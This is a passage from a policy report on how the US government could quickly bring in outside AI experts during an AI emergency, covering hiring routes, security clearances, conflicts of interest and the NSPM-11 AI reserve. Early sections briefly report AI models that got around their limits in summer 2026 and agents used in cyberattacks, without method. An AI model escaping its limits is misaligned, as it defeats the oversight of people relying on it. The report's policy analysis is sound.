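Even with these advantages, the fix will take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The British agency has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. More cryptographers would help find the next weakness, but much of the remaining work falls to engineers who must update or replace equipment.

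The episode is good evidence that the United States and Britain can assess a new mathematical threat within weeks when the companies cooperate, but much weaker evidence that they can diagnose and contain a model.

### Models outside their limits in the summer of 2026

The summer episode was closer to that problem, but there is much less public information about it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5 that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc," while technology companies suggested ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts.

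An incident database hosted by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had just recorded that AI agents played a part in cyberattacks on companies. The entry, *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), is dated July 29. It is unclear whether the attacks helped prompt the talks.

The lawmakers are complaining about organization, not speed. An improvised response can be quick, as the HealthCare.gov rescue was once the White House decided to send for help. But officials who improvise have to work out each time which experts to call, what the company must show them and who can order it to act. If they don't keep the team together afterwards, much of what it learned is lost when its members leave.

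The companies' interest in federal contracts gave the White House some leverage over them, similar to what CMS had over its HealthCare.gov contractors. This leverage works only on companies that want to sell to the government, and even they may resist if they would lose more from openness than they would gain from a contract.

Secrecy makes the response hard to judge. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how a model got around its limits could help someone repeat the failure. But without a public date for the government's first warning, outsiders cannot tell whether it reacted in two days or two months. A hospital using one of the models also cannot adopt a safety measure it does not know about. The episode shows that the White House could get companies to take part in talks, but it does not show that federal experts could have investigated a model if a company had refused to help.

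### A task force with 120 days

Trump announced Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. If its 120-day deadline runs from that date, its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due on February 1, 2027. Clayton will also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta.

That deadline is short for policy work, since the administration spent six months on its 2025 AI Action Plan, but long for an emergency. The task force had been working for 59 days when the NSA issued its notice, and the public warning came from agencies that already had the staff and authority to give one.

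Clayton's position could still be useful. As director of national intelligence, he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and can take a warning straight to the president. His broad remit may also help him settle disputes between departments, but his other duties will compete for his attention. A standing corps could work on a model while he dealt with other matters, such as the economy.

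A task force can recommend such a corps, but its members would need time to study the problem, and officials would then have to find money, posts and legal authority. If the task force reports on time and the government takes another six months to set up a team, the team will start work in August 2027, a year after lawmakers complained about the "ad-hoc" response.

Clayton could also use the report to make the government's speed easier to judge. Outsiders can count the 14 days because the review group gave the date it received Anthropic's results. For the secret discovery and the summer incidents, the task force could publish three intervals: from the first sign to the company's report, from that report to a finished check, and from the check to a warning. Health officials already measure outbreaks this way with the 7-1-7 target. The agencies might object because the companies are withholding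 their discovery dates for security reasons, but even intervals rounded to the nearest week would be more informative than anything released so far.

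## Why bringing in outside AI experts takes months

The NSA could turn to its own mathematicians when AI companies reported weaknesses in cryptography. But to diagnose a failing AI model, the US government would probably need people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and bringing them in usually takes months.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI and two partner organizations, explains why bringing in outside AI experts takes months. Its six researchers interviewed officials and outside experts, then compared the legal routes into short federal service by whom an agency can hire, how quickly, who pays, and what work the hires can do. The report's main figure is three to six months, even for expedited hiring. The researchers did not time any hires themselves and took this figure largely from a guide by the Partnership for Public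 Service, a nonprofit that works on federal staffing. Many of the practical details come from unnamed interviewees, and the report describes the legal rules as of late 2025.

Suppose an American engineer tests models at a large AI company, which pays her partly in stock. An AI system that protects the power grid stops responding to attacks, and a federal agency wants her help for six weeks. She and her manager agree, but she has never held a security clearance.

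### Three ways to hire her

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers lend staff to an agency. The agency and the lender can divide the cost however they like, so a loan may cost the government nothing. The act excludes for-profit companies, so the engineer cannot use it, but a tester at the nonprofit METR probably could. If the engineer moved to a nonprofit, she would have to work there for 90 days before it could lend her.

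The exclusion limits companies' influence over agencies that regulate them or buy from them. If Congress dropped it, the government could borrow people who work on the newest models, but a company could also place employees where they might favor its products. Congress already accepts some of this risk at the Pentagon, which can borrow company employees for short periods through its Public-Private Talent Exchange. For AI emergencies, the researchers suggest safeguards such as time limits, reports to Congress and a ban on helping to write rules. These would barely hinder an emergency team, since its work is mostly technical.

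Borrowing an expert who qualifies typically takes three to six months and sometimes a year, because lawyers on both sides negotiate an agreement and the agency has to certify a new lender. An agency cannot certify a nonprofit until it has a particular person to borrow. After that, the certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so borrowing one person in a quiet year makes the next loan from that nonprofit faster.

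An agency could instead appoint the engineer as an expert or consultant, no matter who employs her. She could serve on and off for years. She could also decline federal pay, which was capped at about $163,000 a year in 2025, and keep her company salary.

Experts and consultants may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in when it is short of staff. This rule presumably stops agencies from using temporary appointments to avoid normal hiring, but in an AI emergency it could keep help from the people who need it. If CAISI's staff already searched models for hidden backdoors and needed five more people to do the same, an outside engineer might not be allowed to join them. An agency with no such staff could appoint her more easily, though nobody there could check her work. Lifting the rule for emergencies would fix this, but an agency might then leave permanent jobs empty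 and call in company employees whenever it fell behind.

Agencies also have to check that these appointments stay within the limits. An inspector general's audit found that the Federal Trade Commission had no documented process for finding candidates.

The last hiring route is Schedule A, which the US Digital Service used for many of its engineers. One of its categories covers any "critical hiring need," including work that regular staff already do. Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months, but the researchers think an agency could conceivably hire someone through this category within days or a couple of weeks. An appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended once for another 30, and nobody can serve under it for more than 60 days in any 12 months. After the engineer's six weeks, 18 days would remain for training or a second emergency.

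Schedule A has no arrangement for sharing costs with her employer and no unpaid option. Federal law generally forbids agencies to accept free labor, partly to keep them from taking on obligations Congress has not approved. A similar rule kept the people who rescued HealthCare.gov from staying on as volunteers. Even at $163,000 a year, six weeks of her work would cost the government only about $19,000. Her company may pay her several times as much, so she might lose a lot of money if it stopped her salary while she was away.

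### Shares, salaries and conflicts of interest

Special government employee status can solve the salary problem. Regular federal employees generally may not accept outside pay for their government work, but special government employees may, so the company could keep paying the engineer. An agency can give the status to someone it is already hiring if it expects in good faith that she will work no more than 130 days in a year. If the emergency lasted longer, she would keep the status for the rest of that year.

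Even with this status, criminal law would bar her from taking a substantial part in matters that would directly and predictably affect her own finances or those of her spouse or outside employer. Selling her shares in her employer would not be enough, because she would still work there. If the company built the failing model, she could not investigate the system she knows best unless the agency found a way to give her a waiver. If a rival built it, she might be free to help, but the rival could object to a competitor's employee seeing its technology.

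To see what the law protects against, suppose the engineer owns $2 million of her company's stock and has to advise on whether to shut its model down nationwide. A shutdown that cut the share price by 10% would cost her $200,000, more than the government could pay her as an expert in a year. She might give honest advice anyway, but a power company that had to act on it could not be sure she had.

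Few people would sell their stock for six weeks of public service. Stock that employees have not yet earned can also create a conflict, so they might have to give up future pay. A government that insists on divestment will lose many of the people with the most recent experience, but ignoring their holdings would give others reason to distrust their advice.

A better compromise is to let her explain the model but have a federal official with no stake in the company decide on a shutdown. The agency could also keep her away from information about competitors and future contracts. Its ethics lawyers need time to design these barriers and decide when to grant waivers, so they should do this work before an emergency.

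Even after leaving government, she could never represent anyone before it on a matter involving specific parties, such as a particular research program, if she had worked on that matter substantially as an official. This prevents people from selling what they learned in office. MIT's lawyers read the law more broadly and warn employees that they may have to avoid all work on the same matter after they return. A researcher who expects to be barred from part of her field may reasonably decline to serve.

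### Contracts signed in advance

The agency could contract with the engineer's company instead of hiring her. Most conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees would then not apply to her, and her shares would be less of an obstacle. But a company investigating its own model would still have an interest in the result. Agencies must also ensure that a contractor does not use its position to gain an unfair advantage in competing for future work.

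Choosing a contractor under the ordinary rules can take up to two years. Agencies have several faster options:

- They can redirect an existing contract if its terms allow. One interviewee said that many intelligence contracts do, but the best-known government-wide technology contracts seem to cover routine computer services.
- They can skip full competition when there is "unusual and compelling urgency." They also don't have to stop work if a losing company files a protest.
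- They can choose several companies in advance and place orders as needed. Setting this up takes several months or more, but each order then takes a few weeks, or at most one to two months.
- Some agencies can use "other transaction agreements," which are exempt from many purchasing rules. These are meant for research and prototypes, and the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has no authority to sign them.

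Even an order that takes a few weeks is slow if attackers are already inside the power grid. For faster help, an agency can put a company on retainer. The company's experts get their clearances and building passes ahead of time, and the company bills only for the hours they work. There is a precedent at FEMA, which takes competing bids on some of its contracts and awards them before disasters.

Contractors may advise officials but may not make the government's decisions or direct its employees. This rule keeps decisions with people who answer to the public. Otherwise, a company could end up deciding how to handle the failure of its own product. The rule also means an agency needs enough experts of its own to question a contractor's advice and develop alternatives. CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff when the researchers wrote, so it could properly supervise only a few outside teams.

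The table shows how each route would work for the engineer.

| Route | Can she use it? | Reported time | Who pays her | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Lender, agency or both | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant | Yes | Can be short, but reviews may delay it | Agency, or her company if she declines federal pay | No work that regular staff do |
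| Schedule A, critical need | Yes | Usually weeks or months | Agency; her company can add to it if she is a special government employee | 60 days in 12 months |
| Contract with advance terms | Yes | Months to set up, then weeks per order | Her company, which bills the agency | Cannot make government decisions |

The government may make direct hiring easier. In June 2026 the White House sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and to the defense and intelligence chiefs. A section of the memorandum refers to special pay and hiring provisions. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), OPM will probably need them because clearances, pay and intellectual property disputes are still substantial obstacles. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute.

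Legal authority alone is not enough. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president keep a standby reserve of executives, largely from industry, for national emergencies. During the Cold War, this reserve had few members, uneven training and very little money. No president ever activated it, and it has been defunct since the Cold War ended.

### Waiting for a clearance

Whichever route the agency chooses, the engineer will probably need a security clearance if the investigation involves intelligence about a foreign attacker. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to "compartmented" information, an especially restricted category, takes six months to more than a year.

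Figures from 2026 are consistent with those ranges. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances, reports the average wait for defense contractors' employees.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If an engineer's clearance case started on January 1 and took the average time, she would get a Secret clearance on July 17 or a Top Secret one on September 1.

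The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026), from the body that oversees vetting reform, gives shorter government-wide averages of 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret in late 2025. But these leave out the slowest 10% of cases. They also include many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide to how long an engineer at an AI company would wait.

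Investigations have become much faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the average investigation time for Top Secret and similar cases fell from 157 days to 60, again excluding the slowest 10%. But pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, so some of this gain may not last.

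Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timing data it analyzed for 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what the government reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials said they had corrected the method starting in fiscal year 2025. If they did, waits may have fallen by more than the published figures show.

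The background check is meant to keep secrets from people who might leak them or give in to pressure. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbors and colleagues, and cutting those interviews would make the check less useful. But contractors' cases now spend longer awaiting a decision than under investigation. Some of that wait is probably time in a queue, which more staff could shorten without making the check less thorough. Moving AI experts to the front of the queue would help them too, though other applicants would wait longer.

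An interim clearance lets someone start work after an initial review, while the full check continues. This can save several months, and one interviewee said the Pentagon had cut the wait for interim clearances to days or weeks. Agencies differ in how much they let people see with an interim clearance. Some allow so little that it is hardly worth having, and an engineer might be let into the building but not be allowed to read the intelligence she came to interpret.

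Clearing experts in advance is comparatively cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000 at the standard rate, so clearing 100 experts would cost somewhat more than $500,000. The agency that needs the experts also has to accept their clearances. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) takes up to two days to accept people who have already been vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council, but interviewees described waits of weeks or months at other agencies.

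### Foreign nationality and past drug use

If the engineer were not a US citizen, she could not get a security clearance, though agencies can sometimes grant more limited access. In 2022, noncitizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates from US universities. The Institute for Law & AI left these researchers out of its study, so its account of the talent shortage is incomplete.

The citizenship rule protects secrets from foreign governments, which may be able to threaten a researcher's family or demand her cooperation. US investigators also have a harder time checking the background of someone who has lived abroad. Dropping the rule would give up some of that protection, but agencies can get much help from foreign experts without sharing secrets. A noncitizen could study a copy of a commercial model and write tests for it, while people with clearances examined the intelligence about who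 had attacked it. This works only if officials separate the classified evidence from the rest, which they may be reluctant to do during an attack.

Drug use excludes some citizens too. Agencies often reject people who used illegal drugs in the year before they applied. Marijuana counts even in states where it is legal. Officials want people who follow rules and show good judgment, and hidden drug use could expose someone to blackmail.

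Agencies apply the standard on past drug use unevenly. The government-wide guidelines set no fixed drug-free period and tell officials to consider the whole person. Some agencies overlook drug use from several years ago, while others tolerate almost none. The researchers suggest requiring shorter drug-free periods for AI experts, or granting waivers when an agency can show in writing that it needs a particular person. Federal law bars current illegal drug users and addicts from holding clearances, so waivers could not help them.

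Lowering the standard for AI experts alone would be unfair to soldiers and analysts who have to meet the usual one. Making it more consistent has fewer drawbacks. If every agency required the same drug-free period and published it, people who wanted to serve could stop using drugs in time, and those with no chance would not waste months applying.

### Officials who cannot judge technical skill

Federal hiring teams are often short of staff and know little about AI. They tend to look for advanced degrees and long résumés, but some capable safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree. A hiring manager may also confuse an engineer who tests models for dangerous behavior with one who builds ordinary software around them.

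Formal hiring requirements hold every applicant to the same standard and make it harder for officials to hire friends. Without them, officials would rely more on personal contacts. That worked for HealthCare.gov, where the White House found good engineers partly through Obama's campaign, but it would favor well-connected people and could fill a team with engineers from the same company.

An agency can keep a common standard and change the test. It could give applicants a faulty model and have experienced engineers assess how they investigate it. Preparing such a test and recruiting people who can mark it both take time. The researchers also recommend that agencies list the AI experts they already employ, including their clearances and any knowledge of biology or cybersecurity, because an agency might already have a suitable engineer on staff.

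New hires also need computers, accounts and building passes, which normally take a few weeks to arrange, so an engineer who received her offer and clearance today might not be able to log in until next month.

### When her employer needs her too

The engineer's manager agreed to release her, but might reconsider if the same attack threatened the company. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can end an employee's loan to the government at any time. OPM advises 30 days' notice where possible, but does not require it. The government could appoint the engineer directly, without an agreement with her company, but she may be reluctant to leave against its wishes.

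As with Michigan's volunteers, a right to refuse makes employers more willing to take part. Without it, a company could lose engineers while trying to contain its own failing model. One expert told the researchers that academics can struggle to get leave for federal service even in ordinary times.

Companies also have reasons to cooperate. They may want good relations with the government or a contract, and a company whose model caused the emergency may hope that helping will limit the damage to its reputation. Its engineers would know the model best, but they would also have the strongest reason to play down what went wrong. In that case, they may be most useful if they stay at the company and work alongside a federal investigator who can see the same records.

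## The US reserve of outside AI experts

An on-call reserve would let the government deal with most of these delays before an emergency, by hiring the engineer, starting her clearance and working out her conflicts of interest. President Trump ordered such a reserve in June 2026, five years after a national commission had proposed something similar. By early December the reserve had no known members, and the most detailed public information about it came from a recruiting website that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had put online by mistake.

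### A digital reserve that Congress never created

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the White House and Congress on national AI strategy, published a final report with a chapter titled *Technical Talent in Government*. Mignon Clyburn, one of the commissioners, said interviews with hundreds of officials had pointed to two problems: the government had too few digital experts, and its leaders did not properly understand what AI could do or where it fell short.

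The commission wanted both a National Reserve Digital Corps and an academy to train new civil servants, as Turner (2021) reported in *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. The academy would need years to produce graduates, but the corps could enroll people who already had the skills. Members would keep their civilian jobs and work for the government as special government employees at least 38 days a year. This minimum matches the traditional schedule of US military reservists, who serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year.

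GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform* lists advising among the reservists' duties. The plan was mainly for regular part-time help, but it could also have sped up an emergency response because members would already have had a federal appointment and known people at the agency.

Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, turned the idea into a bill. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose a Federal Reserve Corps for Digital Talent* (2023) describes a three-year term with 30 days of service a year. The General Services Administration would assign reservists to agencies to help with cybersecurity, staff training and technology purchases. Reservists could get security clearances, and the Labor Department would have to write rules to protect their regular jobs.

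Gonzales told Federal News Network that the House had passed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Will Hurd, another Texas congressman, had promoted a similar idea for years before that. In June 2023 Gonzales and Kelly introduced *H.R. 3855* (2023), which went to two committees and never became law.

In May 2025 Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa proposed a volunteer reserve of private-sector experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, to be connected with the Pentagon before a crisis. In *Mobilizing America's Best*, Nunn (2025) argued that the Defense Production Act of 1950 suited an age of steel plants and shipyards. The act already allows a reserve of executives, which died out after the Cold War, so Nunn was in effect trying to revive that reserve with different skills. Both parties had by then supported some kind of civilian reserve, but Congress had never treated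 it as urgent.

### A corps for AI emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI proposed a National AI Reserve Corps specifically for AI emergencies in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, its November 2025 report on hiring delays. The corps is the only one of the report's six recommendations that the researchers thought might be enough on its own.

A program office in a federal agency would run the corps, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator." It would recruit independent researchers and people from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers. The office would choose them by skill, to avoid having many experts of one kind and none of another. The report sorts the relevant skills into eight groups, including testing models, hardware, and tracing tampering with data.

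The office would start each person's clearance as soon as it had chosen them. Reservists would keep working for their usual employers, so their skills would stay current at no cost to the government. In an emergency, agencies would send requests to the office instead of competing for the same experts. While serving, reservists would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

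Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are particularly prone to poor coordination. Members come from many institutions, have seldom worked together, and may not know who is in charge. The researchers therefore suggest joint exercises with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year, followed by a discussion of what went wrong. The office could save time and travel by holding them alongside big AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway. An exercise that used classified information would need a secure site.

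The researchers compared four possible homes for the corps.

| Home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House | Prestige; experience with the US Digital Service | Few operational staff; exposed to changes in political priorities |
| Department of Energy | Many scientists; long experience of working with outside researchers; a role in protecting the power grid | Emergency response is not its main job |
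| Department of Homeland Security | Legal authority for emergencies; existing contacts with companies | Busy with other priorities; unpopular with some AI researchers |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Home of CAISI, which knows the field | CAISI is small, overloaded and inexperienced in crises |

Homeland Security looks like the strongest sponsor on paper, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a program it sponsored. They mentioned its reputation for bureaucracy and objected to some of its work. This matters for a volunteer reserve because legal authority is of little use if people with the right skills don't apply.

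Congress could create the corps by law, with its own hiring authority and rules for activation. OPM could also set up a version under Schedule A, the flexible hiring rules that the US Digital Service used. The researchers expect executive action to be faster but prefer a law.

### A part-time branch of the Tech Force

The America First Policy Institute proposed a "Tech Force Reserve" on March 31, 2026. Its members would be special government employees who work for the government up to 130 days a year without leaving the private sector. The institute wanted Congress to authorize $100 million to cover pay and security clearances for a Pentagon pilot. In the meantime, the Pentagon could start a smaller pilot under existing law.

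The proposal's main purpose was to help the government adopt AI, and it does not mention a call-up, exercises or job protection. An employer might release someone for a six-week emergency but object to losing them for 130 days, which is half a working year.

The proposed budget also shows how much cheaper an emergency reserve would be. The top ordinary federal salary was $195,200 in 2025, so 130 days of work would cost about $98,000. A clearance would add about $5,000, so $100 million would cover about 970 people, excluding the cost of running the program. If each person served only 20 days, for exercises and one short emergency, the same money would cover about 5,000 people. Pay for days served is therefore unlikely to limit the size of an emergency reserve.

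The Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so there may be plenty of applicants. But expressing interest is easy, and most of those people probably could not diagnose a failing AI model.

### What the memorandum orders

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, on June 5, 2026. Section 5(b) gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of "non-governmental AI talent." The reserve would support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed."

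This deadline is only for starting work, so OPM could arguably have met it by holding a planning meeting. The next paragraph of the memorandum is stricter, requiring defense and intelligence leaders to "develop and implement" an AI curriculum for national security staff within the same 120 days.

Section 5(b) sets no size, budget, pay or call-up rule for the reserve. The words "as needed" imply that somebody will decide when to use it, but the text does not specify who. It also provides no money, and a general clause makes the whole memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations," so OPM has to use existing funds or ask Congress for more.

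OPM must coordinate with the secretary of homeland security. It must also consult the relevant intelligence agencies and seven other officials, including the secretaries of war and energy and the director of national intelligence. The list omits the secretary of commerce, whose department houses CAISI. CAISI may still have some influence through Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who is on the list and has helped run the center.

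It is also unclear whether the reserve is for emergencies. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions and attacks on AI systems, but none of its public provisions uses the term. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it. Section 5 as a whole is about building capacity to adopt AI, and the White House fact sheet presents the reserve as part of a "talent pipeline." OPM could reasonably have read the order as a request for part-time advisers.

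Because the order is short, OPM could find out who was willing to serve before settling on the reserve's size, and could change its design without asking the president to sign a new memorandum. But the order also gives outsiders no standard for judging whether OPM has finished.

### The website that appeared too early

On December 1, 59 days after the deadline, OPM briefly published a draft recruiting site for the reserve. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarizes its report. An OPM spokesperson told the newspaper that staff had published the draft by mistake and that it reflected Trump's order. This confirms the site was genuine, but its details come from one newspaper's report and could change before the official launch.

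The draft described people on call for emergencies, which answered one of the questions the memorandum had left open. They would keep their regular jobs and advise the Pentagon when needed. Their advice would cover which tasks the newest models can be trusted with, how those models go wrong, and the consequences for critical systems. They would probably be special government employees. OPM was still working on conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials, but the reservists would not advise on matters connected with their employers.

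Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold one, the reserve will exclude many of the engineers who know the newest models best, including the one in the last section's example. If OPM sponsors clearances, the reserve will reach more people, but at the recent average processing speed they won't be cleared until the summer of 2027.

OPM has begun the work that section 5(b) ordered, but there is no public evidence that it started by October 3. The reserve is still drafting its recruiting page, so it is probably months away from being able to respond to an emergency.

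### The designs compared

The table compares the two recent proposals with what is known of the official reserve.

| | National AI Reserve Corps (proposed 2025) | Tech Force Reserve (proposed 2026) | AI Strategic Reserve (December 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Federal rates or a special higher rate, with top-ups from employers | Part of a proposed $100 million | Not announced; possibly none |
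| Clearance in advance | Yes, beginning when the office selects a member | Yes, from the same $100 million | Required, but unclear who would sponsor it |
| Exercises | Perhaps twice a year | None proposed | None announced |
| Job protection | Similar to that of military reservists | None proposed | None announced |
| Home agency | One of four candidates | Pentagon, for the pilot | OPM recruits; the Pentagon receives the advice |

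The federal government pays much less than the AI industry, though this matters less for a short emergency than for a permanent job. The America First Policy Institute says that even median software engineers in the AI industry earn over $500,000 a year, or about $42,000 a month. The top ordinary federal salary is about $16,000 a month. An engineer who served for a month on federal pay alone would give up around $25,000.

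The Institute for Law & AI wants the government to encourage employers to make up the difference in pay, including by continuing to grant stock. If the official reserve is unpaid, employers would have to cover the whole salary. A large AI company can afford that, but a small nonprofit may not be able to, and an independent researcher has no employer to pay them. An unpaid reserve would therefore tend to draw its members from the companies with the most at stake in the government's decisions.

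Job protection is the feature OPM is least able to provide by itself. Congress passed a law giving members of the disaster medical teams the right to return to their hospital jobs. NSPM-11 states that it creates no legal rights against anyone, so a reservist whose company refused to take her back could not rely on it. Engineers with rare skills may not worry much about this because they could find another job quickly, but they could still lose unvested stock.

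OPM has some useful experience, although it was not one of the four homes the Institute for Law & AI considered for the reserve. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that OPM's program would also take engineering managers on leave from private companies, and that about 20 companies had signed up. By early 2026 the number had grown to roughly 30, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. OPM also doesn't have the reputation that puts some researchers off Homeland Security.

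But OPM is a human resources agency and does not respond to emergencies. It can build and maintain the roster, but another agency will have to notice a failing model, request help and direct the experts when they arrive. The draft site pointed to the Pentagon. That would suit a failure in a weapon or a military network, but Homeland Security or the Department of Energy would fit better if the model ran a power grid.

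### Company influence and the precedent of DOGE

Reservists from AI companies would advise the government on which AI models it can trust, and their employers sell those models. Barring reservists from matters involving their own employer removes the most obvious conflict of interest. An engineer could still exaggerate the faults of a competitor's model, which could help her company as much as praising its own.

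The rule could also leave the reserve short of people. Suppose the reserve had 60 members, 15 from each of four large AI companies. If one company's model failed, 15 members would have to stand aside, and the other 45 would all work for competitors. The company might then refuse to show them its records. OPM could reduce this problem by recruiting more people from universities and nonprofits, as the Institute for Law & AI proposed.

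The reserve could also give the government influence over companies. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises government contractors, asks in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) whether companies that want to do business with the Pentagon will be expected to lend staff to the reserve. The firm also notes that the memorandum does not specify the terms on which the government could use a company's confidential knowledge. The draft site described volunteers, which partly answers the first concern, but a company that depends on military contracts may not feel free to refuse to lend staff.

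A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic makes this concern more serious. Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questions how the United States would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. If Anthropic's engineers could not or would not join a reserve, it would have fewer people who understood the most advanced models.

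Members of the reserve would likely be special government employees, as members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) were. Critics of that arrangement questioned the ethics of letting people with outside interests work inside agencies. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey who spoke to The Washington Sun about the rules for unpaid roles, said, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult."

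This is a good reason to finish the ethics rules before recruiting anyone, but not to avoid the status altogether. Agencies use it for many kinds of part-time advisers, and it lets companies keep paying the people they release. DOGE's teams also had a much broader job, cutting spending and staff from inside agencies, whereas the draft described reservists who would advise during emergencies. The reservists' role will stay narrower only if the rules limit what they can see and for how long. OPM could also publish each member's employer and the matters that member may not work on, so outsiders could check.

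### Will it last, and will it work?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomes the reserve in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* But the group points out that the reserve has no dedicated funding and no law establishing it, so a new administration could easily drop it. NSPM-11 is evidence of this risk, because it rescinded the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden had issued less than two years earlier.

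The group wants Congress to write a reserve of cleared experts into the annual defense bill. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, calls on Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into law and fund the necessary talent. Waiting for Congress risks a long delay, since the digital reserve bills stalled for years. OPM can enroll the first members under existing law, then ask Congress for money and job protection once it knows what they need.

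Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told The Washington Sun that part-time expert advisers are a "band aid" that would not be enough by itself. They are less useful if nobody inside an agency can spot the weak points and act on the advice, which is a real risk after so many technology workers have left the government.

Supporters of a reserve mostly agree that permanent staff matter. The Institute for Law & AI says they are important too, and the America First Policy Institute proposed its part-time reserve alongside more money for CAISI and the full-time Tech Force. Supporters argue that the government cannot afford to employ enough of the best people all year, so it needs a way to bring them in temporarily. The reserve becomes a band aid only if officials use it to replace the employees who left.

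Nobody can yet say how well the reserve would perform, because it has not held an exercise. A list of impressive names would be little evidence that those people could start work within days. Officials badly overestimated the disaster medical teams in 2002, even though those teams had existed for years and had trained for a familiar kind of emergency. The AI reserve will have neither advantage, so the two exercises a year suggested by the Institute for Law & AI seem like a minimum for the first few years.

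## How to build a reserve: the choices compared

OPM has not announced most of the AI Strategic Reserve's design, so it can still borrow from groups that already exist.

| | Ordinary work | Employment status | Who calls them up | Time to arrive | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | Posts at CDC and health departments | Full-time federal employees for two years | CDC, once a state or country asks | Often within a day | Too few officers for a national epidemic |
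| Disaster medical teams | Jobs at hospitals and clinics | Intermittent federal employees | The HHS secretary | Usual standard of 2–3 days, sometimes 10 or more | Hospitals need the same people in a pandemic |
| US Tech Force | Technology projects at agencies | Full-time federal employees for two years | Nobody; the terms include no call-up | Untested | No emergency role |
| Michigan and Ohio cyber corps | Private security jobs | Volunteers | A state department in Michigan, the governor in Ohio | Not published | Rarely used |
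| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Work for other clients | Employees of contractors | ENISA, when a national authority asks | At least 7 weeks after approval for Moldova | No contract in place for Moldova |
| CAISI | Testing AI models | Federal employees | No formal call-up | Already in place | Few staff and no right to see companies' records |
| AI Strategic Reserve | Jobs outside government | Probably special government employees | Not announced | Not yet operating | No known members after six months |

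EIS officers and disaster medical teams have the best records of arriving within days. EIS officers work for the government full time, while the medical teams serve occasionally, an arrangement that ASPR compares to the National Guard and Reserves. But both groups become federal employees before an emergency, and it is clear who can send them. A government can therefore get a fast response from either full-time or occasional staff, and has to choose between them on other grounds.

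### Permanent staff or an on-call reserve

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI gives four reasons for bringing in AI experts temporarily instead of hiring them permanently: cost, current skills, flexibility and speed.

Cost is a good argument against a large corps but a weak one against a small corps. Egan and colleagues estimate that each specialist would cost $342,000 a year. At that rate, 300 would cost about $103 million a year and 20 would cost less than $7 million. The institute has hundreds of specialists in mind, at salaries that would probably exceed federal pay ceilings. A reserve saves most of the salaries but still needs money for training, and ASPR ran short of that money.

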